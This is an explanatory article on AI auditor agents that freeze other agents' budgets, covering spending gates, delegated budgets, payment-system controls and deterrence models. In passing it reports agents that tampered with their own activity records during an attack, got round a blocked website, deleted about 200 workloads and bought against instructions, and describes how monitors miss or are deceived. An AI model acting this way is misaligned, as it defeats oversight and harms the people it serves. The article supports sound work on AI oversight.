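# Auditor agents with power to freeze budgets: do they constrain other AI agents, and who checks them?

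## What an auditor agent with power over budgets is

An auditor agent is an AI system that examines what other AI agents do and can act on its findings. Some have power over budgets. If one concludes that an agent is breaking the rules, it can cut off the money, computing time or model usage that the agent runs on, and the agent stays stopped until someone restores the supply. The research firm Gartner calls the wider family of products that keep AI agents within bounds "guardian agents". According to IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026), businesses spent less than 1% of their AI agent budgets on such products in early 2026, and Gartner expects that share to reach 5–7% by 2028. Gartner's analysts also warned that guardian agents need independent safeguards of their own.

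### Agents, budgets and transcripts

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) thinks of AI agents as language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The language model only produces text. An ordinary program sends it the goal, reads the action the model proposes (search the web, edit a file, pay an invoice), carries out that action, adds the result to the conversation and prompts the model for the next one. As the software engineer Carl Brown explains in KALW's *An AI agent pitched our newsroom a story* (2026), the program keeps prompting the model for the next action until the tokens run out. Providers bill by the token, a word fragment that the model reads or writes, so every turn of the loop costs money. An agent can also hand part of its work to sub-agents, which run their own loops and may delegate further.

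A budget is the amount of money, computing time or tokens that an agent may use. An agent can't take another turn without tokens, so controlling its budget amounts to controlling the agent. KALW describes a platform called iLands where agents earn tokens by doing small jobs and go dormant when they run out. In August 2026, many of them emailed strangers to plead for work after an apparent coding error wrongly indicated that their tokens were about to run out.

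Most firms worry about budgets simply because an agent might overspend. An advertising executive in Digiday's *Marketers put up guardrails as AI agents reshape programmatic buying* feared that an agent might "blow a quarter's worth of budget in a weekend". A budget can also serve some of the same purposes as a permission. A talk at the conference AI Engineer (2026) described an agent that deleted running workloads, including long training jobs. It was using its human operator's credentials, so nothing it did was technically forbidden. The speaker wanted to replace yes-or-no permissions with a budget that limits an unattended agent along several dimensions.

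The transcript is the auditor's main source of evidence. It records the agent's actions and, if the firm keeps that too, the reasoning the model wrote as it worked.

### A firm with 10,000 tasks a day

A hypothetical firm runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and gives each a budget of $50. In 1% of tasks, the agent breaks the firm's spending rules, say by buying something the task does not need or by renting servers for some other purpose. One auditor agent reads all the transcripts while the tasks run and can freeze any task. On an average day, only 100 of the 10,000 tasks deserve a freeze.

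If the $50 limit holds, the 100 offending tasks can waste at most $5,000, or 50 cents for each transcript the auditor has to read. Auditing can easily cost more than that. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that its real-time filters for policy violations can add over 20% to the cost of running a model, which is over $10 on a $50 task. The comparison is loose, because those filters check a model's outputs as it produces them, and a cheap model could probably read a finished transcript for much less. Still, preventing wasted budget is a weak reason to use an auditor agent. A stronger reason is to prevent the harm an agent can do with $50 of computing, such as deleting files or leaking customer data.

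### Evidence, judgement and mechanism

An auditor of this kind combines the evidence it sees, the judgement it makes and the mechanism that carries out the freeze. Any one of these can fail while the others work.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful treatment of evidence. It lists five questions that an auditor must be able to answer from the record: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the record is trustworthy. Context is easily lost. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent sends an email, but the record omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version and that the agent had then tried again with altered content. Nobody reading that record can tell whether the agent worked around the check. An OpenAI agent did something similar while collecting public data on medical spending.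 When the website of Australia's Medicare refused its request, the agent tried another route. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitoring system should treat that sequence as a red flag.

Nian and colleagues also prove a limit on enforcing rules that software can check mechanically, such as "this tool requires prior approval by the user". They allow three verdicts: comply, violate and undecidable. If the record lacks a field that the rule depends on, the verdict is undecidable, however many other events the record contains. Suppose the firm requires a manager's approval for purchases above $10, but its transcripts show only the purchases and not the approvals. No auditor, however capable, can enforce that rule, because it can't tell which purchases were approved and can only freeze them all or let them all through.

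Sub-agents make it harder to tell from the record which agent is responsible. If agent A hands a job to agent B and the log shows only B's actions, the auditor will freeze B and leave A free to start a replacement. The record also has to be protected from the agents it describes. In the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, roughly one in five of the OpenAI agents involved tried to tamper with their own activity records, according to The Indian Express. Nian and colleagues grade records on a scale that runs from entries anyone can alter unnoticed, through append-only and cryptographically linked entries, to digitally signed ones.

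A firm needs AI only for the auditor's judgement. Ordinary software can check whether a purchase exceeded $10, but deciding whether the task needed the purchase requires interpretation. Nian and colleagues leave rules that require such interpretation as an open problem. The auditor also needs a rule to interpret. Arora complains in The Indian Express that many organisations never write down what an agent may do, so the monitor checks against "a vague, unwritten sense of 'good behaviour'".

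Two rates measure the quality of the auditor's judgement. The detection rate is the share of real violations that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of proper conduct that it wrongly flags. Because proper conduct is so much more common, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. Aegis, a software gate that Nian and colleagues built to check each tool call before it runs, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. An auditor that wrongly flagged 1.2% of the firm's 9,900 honest daily tasks would freeze about 119 of them, more than the number of real violations. The number could be much higher, because Aegis's rate is per call and a task may involve dozens of calls.

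The mechanism is ordinary software that stands between the agent and whatever it tries to use. Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, explains in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* (2026) that this is needed because a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) can describe a boundary but "cannot enforce one". In his design, the agent never holds unrestricted credentials, and a separate checkpoint compares every proposed action with what the agent is currently authorized to do.

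METR, an organisation that studies the risks of AI agents, has described a basic monitor that reviews each proposed action and pauses the run when one looks harmful. According to The Indian Express's summary of METR's analysis, a harmful action may never reach the monitor, fall outside the criteria, or evade detection. A human reviewer may also wrongly clear an action that the monitor caught.

### How a freeze differs from other brakes

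A freeze is a decision, made while an agent is working, to stop its spending until someone allows it to resume. To see how a freeze and the other controls on spending differ, suppose one of the firm's agents has spent $18 of its $50 budget and begins renting servers for a purpose nobody gave it.

A cap is a spending limit that the firm fixes in advance and that ordinary software enforces without judgement. A $50 cap does nothing when a task has spent $18, and at $50 it stops honest and dishonest tasks alike. An alert does not stop the agent even at that point. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026), a vendor's guide, points out that OpenAI's spend alerts notify the account's owners while requests keep going through, and only a separate hard limit makes requests fail. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises a middle course of slowing an agent's calls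 gradually as it nears its limit.

A human approval step holds a single action until a person agrees to it. Aegis, for instance, sorts every tool call into allow, block or pending, and sends the pending ones to a reviewer. That would stop the server rental before any money left the account, but only if someone had listed server rentals as needing approval. The agent also has to wait for a person every time.

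With a freeze, the auditor reads the transcript at $18, judges that the rental breaks the rules and stops all further spending on the task. The files and the conversation so far remain in place. If a person finds that the auditor was wrong, they can lift the freeze, and the agent continues from where it stopped. Termination ends the task permanently, and any unsaved work is lost. So a false freeze, where the agent had broken no rule, normally causes only a delay, while a mistaken termination also destroys work. It is therefore reasonable to freeze on weaker evidence than a termination would require, except when the delay itself would do the damage, for example when the agent is in the middle of repairing a live system.

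In practice firms mix these tools. Digiday reports that the advertising agency PMG gives its staff a daily cap on tokens and that, when someone hits the cap, the agency talks with them and may raise it.

### Auditing, auditability and accountability

Stopping an agent doesn't establish what it did or who was responsible. Nian and colleagues distinguish three ideas that people often confuse. Auditing is the process of reconstructing behaviour from evidence, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility. Auditability means that a system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an audit. Accountability is the goal, reached when an auditor can in fact determine whether the system complied and who was responsible for any violation. Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

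The paper argues that blocking harm in real time doesn't remove the need to examine it afterwards, because a blocked action still needs an explanation, and when a person overrides a block, someone must be able to trace who did so and why. It also argues that the dashboards firms already use to see what their agents do are not enough, because they tend to leave out who was responsible and offer no protection against later changes to the record. The added delay seems minor. Aegis wrote signed records and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each call, while a language model takes seconds to respond. The paper admits that its evidence is limited, since the group built all the tools it tested and has not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

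Their reply to the first objection applies equally to the auditor agent. A freeze has consequences, and if the auditor leaves no trustworthy record of why it froze a task, nobody can hold it to account either. IT Brew reports that Gartner's analysts likewise call for timestamped, unalterable logs of guardian agents.

### The case for using AI to watch AI, and the sceptics

One argument for using AI is that agents produce more work than people can check. If a person needed five minutes per transcript, the firm's 10,000 tasks would take 833 hours to read, which is a day's work for more than a hundred people. According to Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?*, agents act faster, for longer and in greater volume than people can realistically review. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) likewise argues that human attention becomes the bottleneck in firms that run hundreds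 of agents, though Apollo has an interest in saying so because it sells a monitor called Watcher. The stakes per action are rising too. Among the tools that agents use, the share that directly edit files, run code or move money rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen.

Some investigations already depend on AI. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is using AI to sift 50 petabytes of data about its agents' misconduct, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack.

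Alan Shark, in *AI auditing AI*, lists speed and consistency as further advantages and says that an AI auditor does not tire or overlook details. The claim about details is doubtful because, according to Semafor, one AI analyst in the same Hugging Face investigation made excuses for the attacker. Shark also describes several risks. Someone has to audit the AI auditor, and two models trained on similar data may share blind spots. Managers may trust a certificate because an AI issued it, and running a second system costs money and uses energy.

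The sceptics think much of this work needs no AI. According to Inc. Russia, Willison warns that a misbehaving agent may try to deceive another model if it suspects that model is watching, and he would rather rely on detailed logs of network traffic and traditional analysis tools. In the same article, Avery Pennarun, head of the networking company Tailscale, sees nothing fundamentally new from a security standpoint and says agents' network access should follow the same principles as ordinary users'. His company launched Watcher together with Apollo, so he evidently considers the two approaches compatible. Plain rules can also limit what agents do in payment systems. An article in Fortune (2026) describes turning a shopper's request into limits that other systems can enforce, such as fifteen minutes of searching, no purchase and no passing on of purchasing power to another agent.

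Apollo Research's *Watcher* page argues that most real risk depends on context, which lists of permitted and forbidden actions don't capture. For example, uploading code to a shared repository may be safe or dangerous depending on the code and the repository. Likewise, spending $30 on server rental may be exactly what one task requires and a misuse of funds in the next. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* accepts that known controls would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but argues that decades-old security methods won't be enough as agents grow more capable.

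The sceptics seem right that hard limits should come before an auditor. An agent cannot argue its way past a hard limit, and the auditor never has to judge violations that a simple rule can catch. The auditor is then left to judge conduct that stays within an agent's permissions but goes against the purpose of its task, which access rules cannot catch, almost by definition.

### What the evidence can settle

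An auditor agent that takes on this remainder is open to the same problems as the agents it audits. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) identifies these problems using the economic theory of principals and agents, which deals with people who act on behalf of others: the agent has information that the person it serves lacks, it has discretion, and its loyalty is uncertain.

Whether such an auditor constrains other agents depends on how many of the firm's 100 offending tasks it flags, and whether it flags them before the damage is done. It also depends on what a freeze achieves. A freeze may stop the task it hits, or the agent may find another source of money or computing. Freezes may also deter violations, if agents that can expect a freeze break fewer rules.

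The auditor itself may also be unreliable. It may freeze too many honest tasks. It may also be subject to capture, which means that it comes to judge from the standpoint or in the interest of those it audits. Adding a second auditor as a safeguard helps little if the two make correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make the same mistakes on the same cases. The firm can test for some of these problems. In a seeded test, it secretly places a known violation among the real cases and checks whether the auditor reports it. In a back-check, a second examiner independently reviews a random sample of the cases the auditor has already judged, including those it let pass.

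## How a budget limit is enforced and what it can stop

The software that enforces a cap or a freeze can be set up so that it must approve each payment or model call before it goes out, or so that it only reads the bills afterward.

### Approving a call and reading a bill

An agent that has spent $49.20 of its $50 budget, for example, might request another model call. The gate looks up the running total and works out the most the call could cost, using the number of input tokens and the maximum answer length set in the request. If that maximum is 60 cents, the call fits the budget and goes through. Suppose it actually costs 35 cents, bringing the total to $49.55. Another call that could cost 60 cents might then take the total to $50.15, so the gate refuses it or shortens the permitted answer until it fits. A purchase goes through the same steps, except that the agent usually has an exact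 price.

Microsoft built TokenOps, an open-source tool for controlling what agents cost. A thin layer of code around the model and the tools checks how much the task has spent before each call, then allows the call, shrinks it, sends it to a cheaper model or refuses it.

Without a gate, the agent sends its call straight to the provider. The provider answers, records the usage and publishes a total minutes or weeks later. Software can compare the total with the budget and disable the account only after the total is published. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) recounts a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system got stuck repeatedly asking for clarification for eleven days. The team found out from a $47,000 bill, an average of only about $3 a minute.

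Agents can spend much faster than that. Suppose a task with a $50 budget starts 20 sub-agents that each spend $2 a minute, or $40 a minute in total. A gate would start refusing calls after 75 seconds. If the auditor works from billing data that arrive 15 minutes late, the task spends $600, 12 times its budget, before a freeze takes effect. Live transcripts remove the billing delay, but if the auditor takes five minutes to read and judge them, the task has still spent $200. The gate will therefore stop a task this fast before the auditor does, and a freeze saves money only on tasks that spend slowly relative to how fast the auditor reads.

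A freeze also needs the gate, which checks before each call whether the auditor has marked the task as frozen. TokenOps already separates deciding from enforcing in this way. Once a "halt" is triggered, it blocks every later call from that task until a human operator resumes it. Fixed rules trigger the halt in TokenOps, but an auditor agent's verdict could also trigger it.

A gate that checks the budget before each call can still allow overspending when several calls arrive at once. Suppose a task has spent $48 of its $50 budget and 20 sub-agents each ask for a $1 call at the same moment. All 20 requests pass because $2 is still left when each one is checked, and the total reaches $68. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, deals with this by reserving the maximum cost of a call before sending it, then replacing that figure with the observed cost. If the software can't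 tell what the call used, it charges the maximum. With reservations, only two of the 20 calls would go through. By default, TokenOps checks a local copy of the total and corrects the shared figure just after the call. This allows some imprecision but avoids the trip across the network that a strict check would need before every call.

The provider reports token usage only after a call has finished, so a gate that doesn't limit the length of answers can't stop a single large call from exceeding the budget. Ye and Tan concede that their software has this limitation and can only block the next call. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it.

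### Passing a budget down to sub-agents

Microsoft's engineers found a bug in their own test setup. A research agent handed its findings to a summarising agent, and the two were supposed to share a $2 budget. Each ran in a separate process with its own counter starting at zero, so together they could spend $4 while every local check passed. The same bug would let the 20 sub-agents in the example spend $1,000 on a $50 task. The engineers fixed it by moving the count into one ledger that all the agents read and write.

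Many commercial tools don't count by task at all. Microsoft compares TokenOps with four of them:

| Tool | What one budget covers | Can it refuse a call? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | a project or user | yes |
| Portkey | an account key, workspace or provider | yes |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | a user, team, app, model or provider | yes |
| Langfuse | none (it only records spending) | no |
| TokenOps | a single task, a type of agent or a group of users | yes |

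The table is a vendor's comparison of its own product with competing ones. Microsoft admits that LiteLLM's team budgets can cap a multi-step task if all the calls use the same key. It also lists LiteLLM's documentation on budgets for agent sessions among its references, so the gap is probably narrower than it appears in the table.

Ye and Tan state the general principle as a conservation rule. For every resource *r*, such as tokens, money or web searches, the agents working on a task must satisfy

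$$\sum_{j} c_j^{(r)} \leq B^{(r)}$$

where $c_j^{(r)}$ is what agent *j* consumes and $B^{(r)}$ is what the parent holds. The parent first keeps back a reserve, typically 10–15%, and divides the rest equally, by the estimated difficulty of each part, or by negotiation. With $50 and a 10% reserve, each of the 20 sub-agents gets $2.25, which lasts about 68 seconds at $2 a minute. A sub-agent that finishes after spending $1.25 returns $1 to a common pool, from which others can draw. A sub-agent that starts agents of its own can only give them part of what it holds, so the total stays within $50 however deep the chain goes.

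There are at least two ways to enforce a budget limit. *Agent libOS* records every charge against the agent that made it and against all its ancestors. *Token Budgets* (2026) uses a feature of the programming language Rust that lets a program pass on a value but not copy it, so a parent agent that gives $2 to a sub-agent no longer has that $2. The paper also catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets.

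Either way, the software must know which family an agent belongs to. Malhotra (2026), in *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, points out that an agent that states its own identity can escape any limit by changing its name. Once it has used up the allowance for "Sachin", it calls itself "Sachin two" and starts again. Malhotra, who works on internal engineering systems at Anthropic, uses a separate proxy to stamp each agent's identity on its requests, and any jobs the agent starts inherit the stamp.

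### The Agent Contracts experiments

Ye and Tan also tested their approach in four experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, cheap models that are now well behind the frontier. In their approach, a contract is a specification attached to a task that sets out the inputs, the required output, the permitted tools, a budget for each resource, a time limit, criteria for success and the conditions that end the task. The task ends if it exceeds any one of its resource budgets.

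The largest experiment used 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and another tested it and either approved it or asked for a revision. The agents attempted each problem once with a contract (at most 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, with regular updates on the remaining budget) and once without (no token limit and up to six rounds). With the contract, average token use fell by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461, and its variance fell by a factor of about 525. The success rate dropped from 60.0% to 52.9%. The drop was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), but with only 70 problems, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of that size.

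The token cap can't have caused any of this saving, because no run with a contract reached it. A single run of 50,000 tokens would have made the variance about three times what Ye and Tan report. The saving must have come from the tighter limits on rounds and calls, or from telling the agents about their budget, and the study's design doesn't separate the two.

In the second experiment, a researcher, an analyser and a reporter worked through 50 topics on a shared budget of 100,000 tokens. Ye and Tan count no violations of the conservation rule, but this result was close to guaranteed because the software checks the sum of the budgets when it hands them out. The rule also limits only the tokens allocated to agents, not the tokens they use, so the agent that used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 in this experiment doesn't count as a violation. The quality of the reports varied much less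 with contracts (a standard deviation of 1.75 against 9.07), but much of that difference came from one disastrous run without a contract. If that run is excluded, the reduction in variance shrinks from a factor of 26.7 to 1.4.

The two remaining experiments tested whether tight limits make agents' work worse. In 24 crisis communication exercises, agents with a quality threshold and a limit on rounds used 23% fewer tokens than agents without a contract, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating and never submitted anything. In the other experiment, Ye and Tan gave agents 50 logic puzzles. The agents solved 70% in an urgent mode (8 seconds, no extended reasoning), 76% in an economical mode (10 seconds, a little reasoning) and 86% in a balanced mode (30 seconds, more reasoning). In urgent mode 26% of runs hit the time limit, compared with 10%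 in balanced mode, so the limit may have cut off some runs that would have reached the right answer.

In Microsoft's own test of TokenOps, which had a similar aim, the average cost over 27 trials fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the share of runs that finished within the cap rose from 67% to 96%. That completion rate counts a run as a success even if its answer is wrong, and Microsoft says a cost cap doesn't check whether answers are right.

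These experiments provide decent evidence that limits reduce waste, especially from loops. They provide almost no evidence about misconduct because none of them included an agent that was trying to break the rules.

### What a freeze cannot reach and what it can break

Some harmful actions cost almost nothing. According to Malhotra, the agent that deleted running workloads at Anthropic was trying to clean up. One step in its selection process returned nothing, so the filter disappeared and the command matched everything. In 90 seconds, the agent deleted about 200 workloads belonging to some 20 engineers. Delete commands use very few tokens, so no plausible spending limit would have stopped this, and an auditor would have had only those 90 seconds to read, judge and act.

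A limit on actions helps in such a case. A neighbouring team responded by capping the number of deletions per hour, and Malhotra thinks such a cap would have stopped the agent after a few tens of workloads. Staff can override the team's cap in exceptional cases, but not from inside an agent's session. Malhotra also considers how visible a mistake would be when deciding what his agents may do. They may re-enable a skipped software test, because if that is a mistake, the build fails and everyone notices. Only a person may skip a test, because if a test is wrongly skipped, the build still passes while a bug reaches users.

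A freeze also blocks spending only from the accounts that the gate controls. If an agent can use another account, a free service or a server that someone has already paid for, it can keep working. Even inside the controlled account, the meter may be imprecise. The counters in *Agent libOS*, for example, do not represent the provider's bill or the money spent.

A freeze also cannot undo completed actions, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains that the problem is worse between organisations. Once a buyer's agent has agreed to a deal, the other side ships goods or commits its own subcontractors, and the buyer's only recourse is the dispute process.

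A freeze can itself do damage. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from one database to another when the auditor freezes it. Some customers are now in the new database and some in the old one, and staff may change records in both before anyone lifts the freeze, so the agent can't simply continue from where it stopped. Microsoft treats a halt as a last resort because stopping a legitimate task can cause the outage that the firm wanted to avoid. At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switches the task to a cheaper model and instructs the agent to answer from what it has. Reid and colleagues suggest saving the state of long tasks at intervals so that a firm can return to the last good state. A firm could also let a frozen agent spend a small, fixed amount on cleaning up unfinished work, perhaps from the reserve that Ye and Tan hold back, but only through actions that the gate has approved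 in advance.

A freeze can also stop agents that did nothing wrong, because they may need the frozen agent's output or draw on the same pool of money. Reid and colleagues describe the same effect without a freeze. A team of agents shares a daily allowance of calls to an outside service, each uses it freely, and by the afternoon even those that used little have to stop. Giving each task its own budget prevents it from being stopped by a freeze on a shared pool or by other tasks' heavy use.

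### Banks and payment systems as the gate

So far the gate has belonged to the firm that runs the agents. A careless or hostile operator won't install one, so some proposals place it in the payment system, which the operator doesn't control. Denton made the case for this in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on a blog for Bank of England staff that gives his own views, not the Bank's. Payments are easy to measure, and most of them pass through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems, which already have to block money laundering and breaches of sanctions. They could also monitor and block payments by AI agents.

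Denton lists five possible rules:

- Owners would have to register any wallet that an agent controls.
- Payment firms would manage more closely the software interfaces through which agents connect.
- Agents' wallets would have limits on purpose, volume or value.
- Payment systems would flag unusual activity by agents and pass it on for review.
- Authorities would have powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

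The limits on value are caps, and denying service is close to a freeze. Denton calls the approach "reversible unhobbling", meaning that AI systems get access to a useful tool, but someone can later withdraw that access. If the fears turn out to be exaggerated, regulators can relax the rules.

An agent could get around a budget limit by holding a cryptocurrency wallet outside the banking system. Denton replies that most procurement and hiring still runs through regulated finance, and that controls can still be applied where cryptocurrency is exchanged for ordinary money. This seems right for now, though he accepts that it may not last.

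His claim that AI systems cannot act at a meaningful scale without financial access is harder to accept, because Malhotra's agent destroyed 200 workloads without making a payment. A payment gate also won't stop an agent whose operator has already bought the computing power. It works best against harm that requires spending, such as renting servers or paying people.

A bank can see the amount and recipient of a payment, but not the instruction behind it. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a shopper who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer has an order from the shopper's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The agent may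 even have presented a valid access token, because the shopper approved general access weeks earlier.

Luitel's remedy is an authorisation record, signed by the agent's provider, that links the user's account, the particular agent and the limits of the task. Every request includes the task's reference number, and the retailer checks the purchase against the signed limits before accepting the order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already produces some of these records, but it doesn't specify who bears the loss when something goes wrong or how long each company must keep its part of the evidence.

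The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July, would require agents that act for consumers to have documented, limited and revocable authority. A summary of a June draft by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) adds that agents must keep real-time records and may not pass on their authority without the user's express, specific and revocable consent, which would legally limit delegation to sub-agents. The bill also directs the standards agency NIST to find or develop technical standards for delegating and withdrawing authority. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, an agent certified by a recognised body would be presumed to comply unless shown otherwise. The firm expects disputes over liability when an agent misreads an ambiguous instruction or exceeds its authority. Luitel criticises the bill for not expressly requiring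 a chain of evidence across the companies involved.

### The Australian report on systems of many agents

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote their August 2026 report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The report lists possible controls but expressly prescribes none, and it makes no policy recommendations, so it is not government advice to freeze agents' budgets. Its most useful idea is that the available controls depend on who governs the agents.

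An organisation that runs all the agents can stop any of them. It can also limit the number of sub-agents and what they consume, and give agents automatic expiry dates. Another option is recursive shutdown, which stops a parent agent's sub-agents when the parent is stopped. Without it, freezing the parent may leave the sub-agents running with nobody in charge of them. Authority should narrow at each step of delegation, and the software should check it again at every sensitive action.

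An example in the report shows why that second check is needed. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, realises that it meant $10,000, and corrects the figure while the agent is still negotiating. Because the agent checked its limit only at the start, it closes a deal above the new limit. An auditor's freeze would fail in the same way if the software checked for it only when the task began.

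Where several organisations share a marketplace or platform, each can stop only its own agents, so the platform needs controls too. Reid and colleagues suggest waiting periods before transactions become final, so that people have time to step in. They also suggest circuit breakers, modelled on those of stock exchanges, which slow or pause activity when total use of a shared resource crosses a threshold. The platform should keep the thresholds secret so that agents can't game them. Ye and Tan, by contrast, told their agents exactly how much of their own budgets was left, which may account for part of the saving.

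On the open internet, no one can stop everyone's agents. A firm can still limit how many agents it runs, how much they spend and how fast they act. But halting agents across several platforms would require operators to cooperate, and they have no forum for that. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if its halt interrupted other people's business.

### Caps compared with freezes

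A cap needs no auditor of its own, because a firm can test it in minutes by giving a trial task a $50 budget and trying to spend $51. An auditor, unlike a cap, may be swayed by arguments that the supervised agent has written into the transcript. Written instructions to the agents are no substitute for a cap either. Malhotra reports that one such instruction works about 80% of the time, while the proxy that enforces the cap counts spending and refuses requests over the limit.

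People exercise judgement when they choose a cap, before the agent starts the task. If most tasks need $5 and a few honest ones need $45, a $50 cap lets an agent with a $5 task misuse up to $45. Lowering the cap to $10 reduces the possible misuse to $5 but also stops the honest tasks that need $45. The firm can give each type of task its own cap, which narrows the gap between what a task needs and what the agent can spend but doesn't eliminate it.

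A freeze can help in that gap. An agent renting servers for its own purposes at $1 a minute would take 50 minutes to reach a $50 cap. An auditor that reads the transcript every five minutes could stop it within 10 minutes, saving at least $40. Preventing whatever the agent would have done with the servers matters more than the money. This only works if the auditor recognises the violation, and each false freeze does the damage described above to a legitimate task.

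Fixed rules can do some of this work. TokenOps halts a task when the same action keeps producing the same result, even if much of its budget remains. Microsoft keeps language models out of the decision to stop because, it argues, a system under control shouldn't decide whether to stop itself. That argument doesn't rule out an auditor agent, which is a separate system, but it does require evidence that the auditor is independent.

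*Token Budgets* recommends layered limits, with a limit for each agent inside the provider's cap. An auditor's freeze would fit inside both. The cap still limits what an agent can spend if the auditor misses a violation, but no cap can correct a mistaken freeze on an honest task, so someone has to find the mistake and lift the freeze. Microsoft leaves measuring how often TokenOps halts agents correctly to future work, even though those halts follow fixed rules.

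## When the threat of a freeze deters misconduct

An auditor that examines one task in eight and recognises 80% of the violations it examines will freeze only 10 of the firm's 100 offending tasks each day and miss the other 90. That auditor is worth having mainly if the risk of a freeze deters agents from breaking the rules. Economists study this kind of deterrence with a model called the inspection game, which they have also applied to tax audits and arms control.

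### The inspection game

Suppose an agent gains *g* from a violation that nobody detects. The auditor examines a random share *p* of tasks with a detection rate of *d*, so it catches a given violation with probability *pd*. An agent that it catches gains nothing and loses *L* through the freeze. An agent that complies ends up with zero. On average, a violation is worth

$$(1-pd)\,g - pd\,L$$

which is negative when

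$$pd > \frac{g}{g+L}$$

If *g* is 10 and *L* is 90, in whatever units are used to measure the agent's success, the right-hand side is 10%. If *d* is 0.8, *p* must exceed 12.5%, so the auditor must check more than 1,250 of the firm's 10,000 daily tasks. Deterring an agent that stands to gain 30 instead of 10 requires an audit rate above 31%.

It's hard to keep *L* high because a freeze can only take away what the agent has yet to gain from its task. Near the end of the task, the agent may have only 5 left to lose, and the audit rate then has to exceed 83% to deter a violation. An audit rate that deters violations early in a task may therefore be too low later.

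If the auditor reads every transcript, *p* is 100%, and in theory the auditor would deter these agents even if it recognised only 11% of violations. This is probably too optimistic, because the model assumes that agents give any weight to losing their budget.

### False alarms weaken the threat

An honest agent also risks a freeze. If the auditor has a false-alarm rate of *f*, an honest agent loses *pfL* on average, and complying is better than violating only when

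$$p > \frac{g}{d(g+L) - fL}$$

With *f* = 0.05, the threshold rises from 12.5% to about 13.2%. The increase is small because the auditor is still much more likely to freeze a violator than an honest agent. With *f* = 0.4, the threshold is about 23%. If the auditor flags honest and dishonest tasks equally often, no audit rate deters misconduct, because behaving well no longer lowers an agent's chance of being frozen.

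The formula assumes that a false freeze harms the agent as much as a justified one. If a person quickly lifts the false ones, honest agents lose little and the threshold falls back towards 12.5%. But this requires staff to review the freezes. If the auditor examines 13.2% of tasks and every agent complies, it still wrongly freezes about 66 tasks a day. Reviewing them at half an hour each takes 33 staff hours a day.

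*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator with a similar bottleneck. Partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. When there are too few people to review what the AI flags, the false-positive rate matters as much as how hard the regulator looks for violations.

### Why a harsher penalty may change nothing

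So far the audit rate has been fixed. Suppose instead that the auditor chooses it, that each audit costs the auditor *c* = 1, and that each violation it catches is worth *b* = 50 to it. Leave false alarms aside for the moment. If a share *v* of tasks breaks the rules, an audit brings in *vdb* on average, so auditing pays only when

$$v > \frac{c}{db} = \frac{1}{0.8 \times 50} = 2.5\%$$

At the firm's violation rate of 1%, an audit brings in 0.4 and costs 1, so the auditor cuts back. Once the audit rate falls below 12.5%, agents gain from violations and commit more of them. When the violation rate passes 2.5%, audits bring in more than they cost, and the auditor increases them again. A violation rate of 2.5% and an audit rate of 12.5% is the only combination at which neither side can gain by changing its behavior. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium because each side mixes its two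 options in fixed proportions.

The penalty *L* doesn't appear in the formula for *v*. If the firm doubles *L* to 180, the equilibrium audit rate falls to 6.6%. Agents still commit 250 violations a day, but the auditor catches 13 of them instead of 25.

Tsebelis (1989) derived this result for police and speeding drivers in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*. Police have less reason to patrol when drivers obey the limit. He argued that economists who expected higher fines to reduce crime had missed this and treated the police like the weather, which doesn't respond to what people do. He called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island. By the same reasoning, rewards for good behaviour also leave the violation rate unchanged.

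Tsebelis extends the argument to managers and their subordinates. Harsher penalties let a manager monitor less often, but reducing violations requires changing the monitor's payoffs. If the firm doubles the auditor's reward per catch to 100, the violation rate halves to 1.25%.

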